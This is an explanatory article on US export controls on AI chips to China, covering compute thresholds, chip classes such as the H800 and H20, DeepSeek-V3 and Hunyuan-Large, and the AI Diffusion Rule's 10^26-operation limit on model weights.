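# Second-tier and frontier language models in US export controls on China

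## What frontier and second-tier mean, and how chips become training compute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the specialised chips on which companies train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, has revised the restrictions several times, most recently in November 2026, when it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it imposed the controls because models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and because China wants such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS added that it had tried to keep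 the controls narrow enough to spare ordinary trade.

The controls have never cut China off from computing power altogether. Chinese companies have kept training language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. They have used chips just below the limits, chips they bought before the limits took effect, and rented chips. Much of the policy argument is about whether the United States can accept Chinese models that are good but behind, so long as China does not train the best ones.

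### Frontier and second-tier models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. A second-tier model is a capable general-purpose language model that is clearly behind the frontier of its date. Both categories are relative, so a frontier model can become second-tier when another company releases something better. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it appeared in March 2023, but by late 2026 it was weaker than models anyone could download for free.

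Analysts disagree about how far a model must trail the frontier to be "clearly behind", and they measure the distance in two ways. One is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier AI as the models that are the largest yet in training compute and that may pose significant risks to national security. On Belfield's figures, GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs since 2018 at 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a training run that matches today's largest will have about a quarter of the frontier's compute in a year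 and less than 6 percent in two years.

Governments like this measure, Belfield explains, because they can estimate the computing power a model will need before training, whereas they often learn what the model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. Compute thresholds serve as a stand-in for capability, and their designers expect to raise them as the frontier moves.

The other way is to test the model. Evaluators give it problems in mathematics, science or programming, or long software tasks, and compare its scores with those of the leading models. They often express the difference as the number of months since the first model reached the same score.

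A model can rank as frontier by training compute but second-tier by test scores, or the reverse. Training methods improve, so a later model gets more ability out of the same number of operations. US officials acknowledged this in the Federal Register (2025), writing that performance may keep rising as developers increase both the scale and the efficiency of their models. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain part of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. Both measures can also be inaccurate. Many companies do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If two models both score near the maximum on a test, the scores will hide a real difference between them, and a model trained on similar questions can score well without being as good at other tasks.

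A hypothetical company trains a model on a tenth of the frontier's compute. If the compute used in frontier runs grows 4.2 times a year, the frontier passed that level about 19 months ago. But because the company used newer methods and some distillation, its model matches the best model of six months ago on the usual tests. Whether it counts as second-tier depends on whether one measures the gap in compute or in test results. Test results are closer to what worries officials, since anyone designing a weapon would draw on what the model can do. However, BIS has to decide on a shipment of chips before anyone trains a model on them, so it has no model to test.

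### Where the computing power goes

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model reads text as tokens (short words or parts of words) and predicts each next token. The training software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

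Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer gives the model problems, has it write many attempts at each, and scores them, for example by running the code it wrote or checking a numerical answer. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the computing power in this stage is used to write the attempts.

Inference, the third use of computing power, begins after training. Every token a model writes for a user takes operations, and a model that reasons at length before answering can use many times more than one that answers at once. A weaker model given plenty of computing power for inference can sometimes match a stronger one that answers briefly. Inference also matters to the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was aimed at computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced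 models.

For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. In training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Inference skips that step, so generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13), or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

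Many recent models have a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters, the active ones, on each token. Only the active parameters belong in the formula. For example, a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens. Using all 600 billion in the formula would give a figure fifteen times too high. The design is attractive to a company short of chips because the model can store a great deal without using all its parameters on every token.

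### From chip speed to training compute

The same total can be worked out from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run uses. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips wait for data from their own memory and from one another, and some fail. Large training runs commonly reach 30 to 50 percent.

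For peak speed, US rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the control-list entry for advanced chips, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels that advantage. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used.

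Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 2 × MacTOPS is the same figure that manufacturers print on datasheets as TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second. Dividing a chip's TPP by the bit length gives this speed. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold in its rules, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, which works out to roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 9.9 × 10^14.

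Now take 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is enough to pretrain the 400-billion-parameter model above. It is also about one and a half times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the cluster could have produced a frontier-sized model in 2023. If frontier runs kept growing at McGuire's rate, the same 90 days of computing would have been about a fiftieth of a frontier run by spring 2026.

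By the same formula, limiting the speed of each chip does not by itself limit the model, because a company can use more chips or run them for longer. A chip just under the 4,800 TPP threshold has about 30 percent of an H100's peak speed. A company could reach the same total with about 33,000 such chips in 90 days, or with 10,000 in a little under ten months, if utilisation stayed the same. In practice, utilisation tends to fall in a larger cluster because there are more connections to manage and more parts that can break. The electricity bill also grows. Analysts compare mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing the combined TPP by 15,800. McGuire likewise treats performance times quantity as the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production, and notes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, openly plans to compensate for the lower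 quality of its chips with larger numbers.

TPP is a theoretical peak, and Del Sozzo and colleagues caution that manufacturers' figures assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time. How far actual performance falls short of the peak also varies by chip. The rated performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C is close to the H100's, according to McGuire, but researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it performed only 60 percent as well. TPP also leaves out memory. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has about the same processing speed but moves data in and out of memory faster, which helps most when a model is generating answers.

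### How an export control works

Congress gave BIS its main powers in this field in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the agency keep a list of controlled items and require exporters to get a licence from it before shipping them. BIS also regulates re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. It claims authority over many chips made abroad with US technology, including those that Nvidia designs and has manufactured in Taiwan.

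Suppose an American company wants to send H100s to a data centre in Shanghai. It first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090 covers advanced chips. The H100's TPP of 15,800 is far above the 4,800 threshold. The company then checks whether the entry requires a licence for China, which it does, and whether an exception applies. If none does, it must apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision.

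The review policy, the standard BIS and the other agencies involved use to judge the application, largely determines the outcome. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming denial. BIS adopted a presumption of approval in October 2023 for most licence applications outside the countries of greatest concern.

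A change in review policy can open a market without changing the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is no longer the default.

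The countries of greatest concern make up Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rules name Macau separately but generally treat it the same way. The stricter treatment also applies to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Europe.

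For years, Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips. A licence requirement applies when a chip is moved, and a company that uses someone else's chips over a network, known as remote access, has not imported anything. McGuire noted that the controls let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services but forbade them to own them.

### Tiers of models, chips and countries

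"Tier" can describe chips as well as models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Entry 3A090 sorts chips into classes. The upper class, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also have high performance for their silicon area. The lower class, 3A090.b, covers certain less powerful or less dense chips, some with a TPP as low as 1,600. People sometimes call these chips, or older Nvidia products in general, second-tier. But a chip's tier does not determine the tier of the models trained on it. A company with enough second-tier chips and enough time can carry out a very large training run, and many mediocre models have been trained on clusters of H100s.

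The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers too. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for each group. The favoured destinations included Canada, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. Commentators called the large middle group "tier 2", which referred to its access to American chips, not the quality of its models. China was in the most restricted group. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

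No export rule found so far defines a second-tier model. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to regulating models themselves, by adding the trained parameters of certain models to the control list. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since removed that entry and most of the rest of the rule. In the November 2026 rule, BIS refers to "advanced SI models" (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI), but it bases the new licence requirement on how much computing power a data centre supplies. Under any of these rules, the quality of the models China could train has depended on how many chips its companies could obtain, how fast those chips were and how well engineers used them.

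## October 2022 to January 2025: limits on chips, and the models trained within them

In September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its first general limits on AI chips, the US government changed its aim for export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (White House, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

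Under a sliding scale, officials accept that the other country will have second-tier capability. They consider how far behind it is, and can allow sales of an older generation of chips when American companies release a new one. China would always have had decent chips to train models on, but those models would have stayed behind as long as American chips kept improving. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that US policy had long assumed China was running the same race a few steps behind, still dependent on Western technology, and that the American lead would last. On that assumption, selling older chips to China does little harm.

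If the aim is the largest possible lead, even an old chip is a problem when it helps China catch up, however far behind China remains. Sullivan justified the change by saying that advances in computing were leading to discoveries in almost every scientific field and driving military modernisation. He also cited the sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's military over time as well as prevent it from acquiring particular items.

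Sullivan was talking about chips, however, and did not mention language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two months later. The phrase "as large as possible" also does not settle how good a Chinese model may be before the United States should try to stop it. BIS had to turn the aim into numerical limits, and its first limits were loose.

### The limits of October 2022

BIS began with individual companies. In late August 2022 it notified Nvidia and AMD, two American designers of AI chips, that certain sales to China would need a licence, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary. The general rule followed on 7 October. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

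- its processing speed was 4,800 or more on an early version of the TPP measure, which BIS revised and named a year later;
- it could exchange data with other chips at a combined 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new chip entries to bring in about 1,600 more applications a year. It would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

The second condition makes sense because a large language model does not fit on one chip. Developers spread its training over hundreds or thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Fast chips with slow links are therefore less useful for large training runs, and BIS did not restrict them. It set its two thresholds at or just below the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip from 2020, which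 has a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was far above both thresholds.

The rule's numerical limits were also fixed, so as American companies developed faster chips, the gap between those chips and the best that China could freely import would grow without any further decision by BIS. In that respect the rule did follow Sullivan's aim.

A separate control on supercomputers also covered many chips below the main limits. Exporters needed a licence if they knew their goods would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling.

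The supercomputer control could in principle have limited large AI clusters built from permitted chips, but BIS expected it to produce only five more license applications a year. The control defined a supercomputer by its performance with the high-precision numbers that scientists need to simulate explosions or airflow, whereas developers train language models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Whether the control applied also depended on what the exporter knew about the customer's plans.

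### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence under the main limits only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia designed chips for China that met only one. These were the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, says the H800's link speed was reduced from 900 to 400 to comply with regulations. Nvidia did not reduce TPP, the measure of speed that matters most for training compute. The H800's TPP was the same as the H100's, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

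Chinese companies could buy these chips legally for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security then acknowledged that other chips could provide "nearly comparable" training capability to the ones it had controlled. By then it was writing explicitly about frontier models, which it feared China could use for autonomous combat systems, target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyberattacks.

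### The repair of October 2023

BIS dropped the condition on link speed. From 17 November 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

Without a further change, companies could have bought more chips of a smaller size. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres

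If a designer divided an H100 into eight small chips, each would have a TPP of just under 2,000, well below 4,800, but the same performance per square millimetre (density) as the original, about 19. Under the revised rule, any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 falls into the upper class, so all eight would still need a licence. To avoid that class, the designer would have to make the chips slow for their size, which wastes expensive silicon.

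BIS put a band of weaker chips into a lower class as part of what it called a tiered approach. It thought a company with enough money could still train large AI systems on these chips, but it kept some of its earlier tolerance by offering lighter terms through a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment to China, and the government had 25 days to object. The exception also covered the fastest gaming chips, but not sales to military users.

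### Why the H20 still passed

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside even the lower class. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia made it from the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing power disabled, so its density is about 2.9.

The thresholds explain this design. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 avoids the lower class only if its density is below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. That is nearly twice the largest single piece that standard chipmaking machines can print. Below a TPP of 2,400, the density only has to be under 3.2, so a chip just below 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres, slightly less than the H100 has. The H20 was therefore close to the fastest single-piece data-centre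 chip that Nvidia could sell in China without a licence or a notification.

| Limit or chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | Performance density | Export to China from October 2022 | Export to China from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limit | 4,800 or more | and 600 or more | not used | Licence | Replaced |
| October 2023, upper class | 4,800 or more | not used | any | – | Licence |
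| October 2023, upper class, denser chips | 1,600 or more | not used | 5.92 or more | – | Licence |
| October 2023, lower class | 2,400 to 4,800 | not used | 1.6 to 5.92 | – | Notification |
| October 2023, lower class, denser chips | 1,600 or more | not used | 3.2 to 5.92 | – | Notification |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
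| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Licence | Licence |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Free | Licence |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free |

The rows for the 2023 limits apply to data-centre chips. "Free" means the chip needed neither a licence nor a notification under these limits.

After BIS dropped the condition on links, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the usual 80 on an H100. Neither TPP nor performance density measures link speed or memory. In training, a company needs six or seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, but the difference is smaller when a model is generating answers. This made the H20 more valuable than one would expect from its TPP, and the US government was still arguing over its sale in 2025.

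### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

In November 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The model is open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie 2024), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Tencent had trained the model on H20s and that hardware limits were therefore failing.

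Gupta and colleagues studied the files that Tencent published with the model. They report that, according to the accompanying description, Tencent trained the model on H20s. They also examined the code to see which chips could have run it. The code uses a communication library that works only on Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD, and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which rules out older Nvidia chips. It also lets chips in different machines read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre chips. The code is configured for eight chips per machine and several network connections, so Tencent probably ran it in a data centre.

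The researchers acknowledge that the code cannot distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's own description. The training framework that Tencent released is for fine-tuning, according to a copy of the description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model and takes far less computing power than pretraining, so a company can easily do the two on different chips. Tencent also had access to restricted hardware. Gupta and colleagues found that its researchers had used A100s for an image model in May 2024, and H100s appear in a paper by a team that had announced a video-game model under Tencent's name.

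The claim is still plausible. Tencent reported pretraining the model on about 7 trillion tokens, which requires roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, about 4,700 H20s could do that in 90 days, a modest cluster for a company of Tencent's size.

It is unclear how much the result would mean. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but they cannot have meant TPP, on which the H20 reaches only 15 percent of the H100's figure. They also called Hunyuan-Large state of the art after comparing it with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2. The comparison shows that Tencent had a strong second-tier model, but not that the model matched the best from OpenAI or Anthropic.

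### DeepSeek-V3

A month later DeepSeek released a model with much better documentation. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which was then 21 months old. In training compute V3 was clearly second-tier.

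DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800 hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final stages. On 2,048 chips, the pretraining takes about 54 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made V3 famous. DeepSeek said this excludes earlier research and experiments. The final stages took so few hours partly because DeepSeek used distillation, training V3 on reasoning from a model in its R1 series. V3's total doesn't include the hours spent on that other model.

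*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how much progress in language models depends on computing power, notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. The pretraining hours, at least, are plausible for a model of that size and don't require a hidden supply of better chips. Dividing the FLOP by the hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35 percent of an H800's peak at 16 bits. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, so the 8-bit peak is a better comparison, and the rate is about 17 percent of that.

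V3 did far better on the tests of the time than would be expected from its training compute. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models. V3 scored 59.1 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on mathematics tests it led the models that answer without long reasoning. It was behind both American models on factual knowledge in English, and slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks. DeepSeek made these comparisons itself and mostly left out the new reasoning models, the first of which, o1, OpenAI had previewed in September.

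### How DeepSeek worked within the limits

Most of V3's economy came from its design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many, for similar or worse results. Meta's model uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs 2,448 billion operations per token in training, against 250 billion for V3. The two models read roughly similar amounts of text, so this tenfold difference accounts for nearly all of the saving in hours. (Multiplying 250 billion by V3's 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the standard formula.)

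But mixture of experts requires a lot of communication between chips, which was the H800's weak point. The parts of the model, called experts, sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, communicating between machines took about as long as computing. DeepSeek therefore wrote a schedule in which chips work on one batch of text while exchanging data for another. It sent each token to at most four machines, because the links between machines were about a third as fast as those inside them. It set aside 20 of the processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, just to move data. It also saved enough memory to avoid a common way of splitting models that relies heavily on fast links inside a machine.

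DeepSeek had to devote engineering time and part of every chip to working around the 2022 limit on link speed. But a skilled team could do this, and the chips still had the H100's full processing speed.

DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic also affects the later limits. Because TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, a developer who can train at 8 bits gets up to twice as many operations from a chip with a given TPP as one who trains at 16 bits. Training at 8 bits is difficult because small rounding errors build up. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2 percent. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek had the chip transfer partial sums to more precise units at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error then stayed within 0.25 percent of that of the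 16-bit versions.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over its chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model the same size as V3 and trained heavily with reinforcement learning. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, rates its reasoning as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. R1 was therefore close to the frontier on test results, although its base model had been trained with a small fraction of the compute used for the largest American models.

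R1's release started a public argument about which chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said it had about 50,000 H100s, which would have been illegal exports. He offered no evidence. Others thought DeepSeek had a mix of H800s, H20s and some H100s. DeepSeek's own papers mention H800s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware, reports that DeepSeek also answers users' requests on H800s, with groups of 32 chips processing prompts and groups of 144 generating the answers.

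The two sides were partly talking about different things. DeepSeek had reported the chips used for one training run, while Wang was estimating all the chips the company owned. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and still have had many thousands of other chips for experiments, R1 and serving users.

In assessing the controls, the type of chip DeepSeek used matters more than how many it had. If it relied on H800s, it could have bought them legally until autumn 2023, and the problem was how BIS wrote the first limits. If it had large numbers of H100s, the limits were sound but someone had evaded them. Gupta and colleagues write that Chinese companies had evaded the limits through smugglers, subsidiaries and rented chips. They cite *Financial Times* reporting that iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under US restrictions, had used A100s through a cloud provider. The evidence suggests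 that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

### Had the controls failed, or not yet taken effect?

Gupta and colleagues had taken the first view before V3 appeared. They argued that better software makes old hardware more useful, so any limit on chip performance becomes less effective over time. Each time BIS lowered the limit, Nvidia would design a chip just below it, and Chinese companies would learn to train on that chip. Stockpiles and Huawei's own chips would fill the remaining gaps. On this view, further tightening would reduce American companies' sales while Chinese models stayed about as close to American ones as before. They suggested that the government instead identify the most harmful uses of AI, build tests for them, and train its own models on limited hardware to find out what China could achieve.

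The second view was that the controls had barely begun to work. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's chips were largely ones that the United States had not banned or had banned too late. He wrote that V3 continued the normal fall in training costs and was close to American models seven to ten months older. Far more capable models, he argued, would take millions of chips, which China could not get if the controls held. Amodei had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes an interview in which Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

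On this view, the gap would widen as training runs outgrew the H800s that Chinese companies already had. A run the size of GPT-4's would have taken DeepSeek's cluster about eleven months. To finish a run ten times larger in 54 days, the time V3 took, DeepSeek would have needed some 124,000 H800s. Zhao and colleagues noted that the biggest companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance in China, already had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

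Better software does not remove the advantage of having more chips, because American developers can use it too. Google introduced the number format that Tencent used for Hunyuan-Large, Microsoft wrote the library that splits the model across chips, and DeepSeek published its own methods. A company with ten times as many chips can apply the same improvements and train a larger model. But efficiency does help a follower reach any given level of ability, which is the weakness in a policy meant to keep China from models of a particular strength. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing near-frontier models.

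V3 and R1 are strong evidence against the effectiveness of the October 2022 limits, which allowed sales of the H800, a chip with the full processing speed of an H100. They are much weaker evidence about the October 2023 limits, because BIS had stopped unrestricted sales of the H800 by then. Hunyuan-Large would be a test of the 2023 limits if Tencent did pretrain it on H20s, but that is the least certain part of the evidence. A fair test required models trained mainly on chips that Chinese companies had bought after November 2023, and in January 2025 few developers had published enough about their hardware for outsiders to identify such models.

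## January to May 2025: a training-compute threshold enters export law and is shelved

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export rule to distinguish between AI models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with quotas for most countries. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the rule's export controls on model weights as the first ever.

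BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration shelved the rule before then, so no company had to get a licence for a model under it.

### What the control covered

The new entry on the control list, 4E091, applied to exports to every country. BIS would have presumed approval for companies from the United States and 18 close partners, and denial for everyone else. A company from one of these 19 countries could keep its weights without a licence almost anywhere outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, if the data centre met certain security standards.

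The rule restricted where model weights could be sent. It placed no new restrictions on people abroad using the most advanced models through an app or a programming interface, so a Chinese developer who could get access to a controlled model that way could still collect its answers and use them for distillation.

The rule also did not forbid anyone to train a model above the threshold. It covered closed models trained abroad on controlled chips, so a Chinese company that passed 10^26 operations on H800s would in principle have needed a US licence to send the weights to another country. BIS could hardly have enforced that inside China. It still relied on its chip limits to keep Chinese companies from training such models.

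Developers had to count the operations used in pretraining and all later training, but not those used to collect and sort data. The rule's technical note derives the standard formula for training compute from a simple example.

BIS also anticipated distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent training it too. For example, a small model might be trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a closed model that took 9 × 10^25. Each is below the threshold, but the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the small model would have needed a licence.

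### Why BIS chose 10^26

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations for two reasons. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered such models too, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, which BIS placed at that level, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security.

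The Bureau of Industry and Security chose not to control second-tier models because they had already spread, although it wrote that models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities".

BIS wanted to prevent even a single leak of a model above the threshold. Anyone who obtained the weights could copy them endlessly and would find it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons.

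When BIS issued the rule, probably no released model had reached the threshold. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list compiled by a research group that tracks AI development, gives these estimates:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Closed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Closed |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Closed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Open |
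| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Closed |
| Grok 3 (unveiled February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Closed |

Most of these figures are rough. Where developers published too little, Epoch estimated training compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models of known size. An error that large could put Gemini 1.0 Ultra just above the threshold. For some models, such as OpenAI's o1, Epoch gives no figure. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was clearly above the threshold, but xAI unveiled it a month after the rule came out.

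The largest Chinese models were well below the threshold. Epoch estimates that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations for GLM-4-Plus and 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about a thirtieth of the threshold.

### How open-weight models could raise the threshold

BIS exempted all open-weight models. It knew of none above 10^26 operations, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and thought that for the time being their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. Under the exemption, a developer could have published the weights of a model of any size without a licence.

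A company could also fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the resulting weights closed, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The rule's introduction gives that limit as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the control-list entry gives it as 2.5 × 10^25 or a quarter of the compute used to train the best open-weight model (calculated as described below), whichever is higher. Even 2 × 10^25 is about six times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so the limit would have affected very few companies.

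The strongest open-weight model also helped to set the threshold for closed ones. In simplified form:

threshold = 10^26 or E, whichever is larger

E is the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody planning an attack would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

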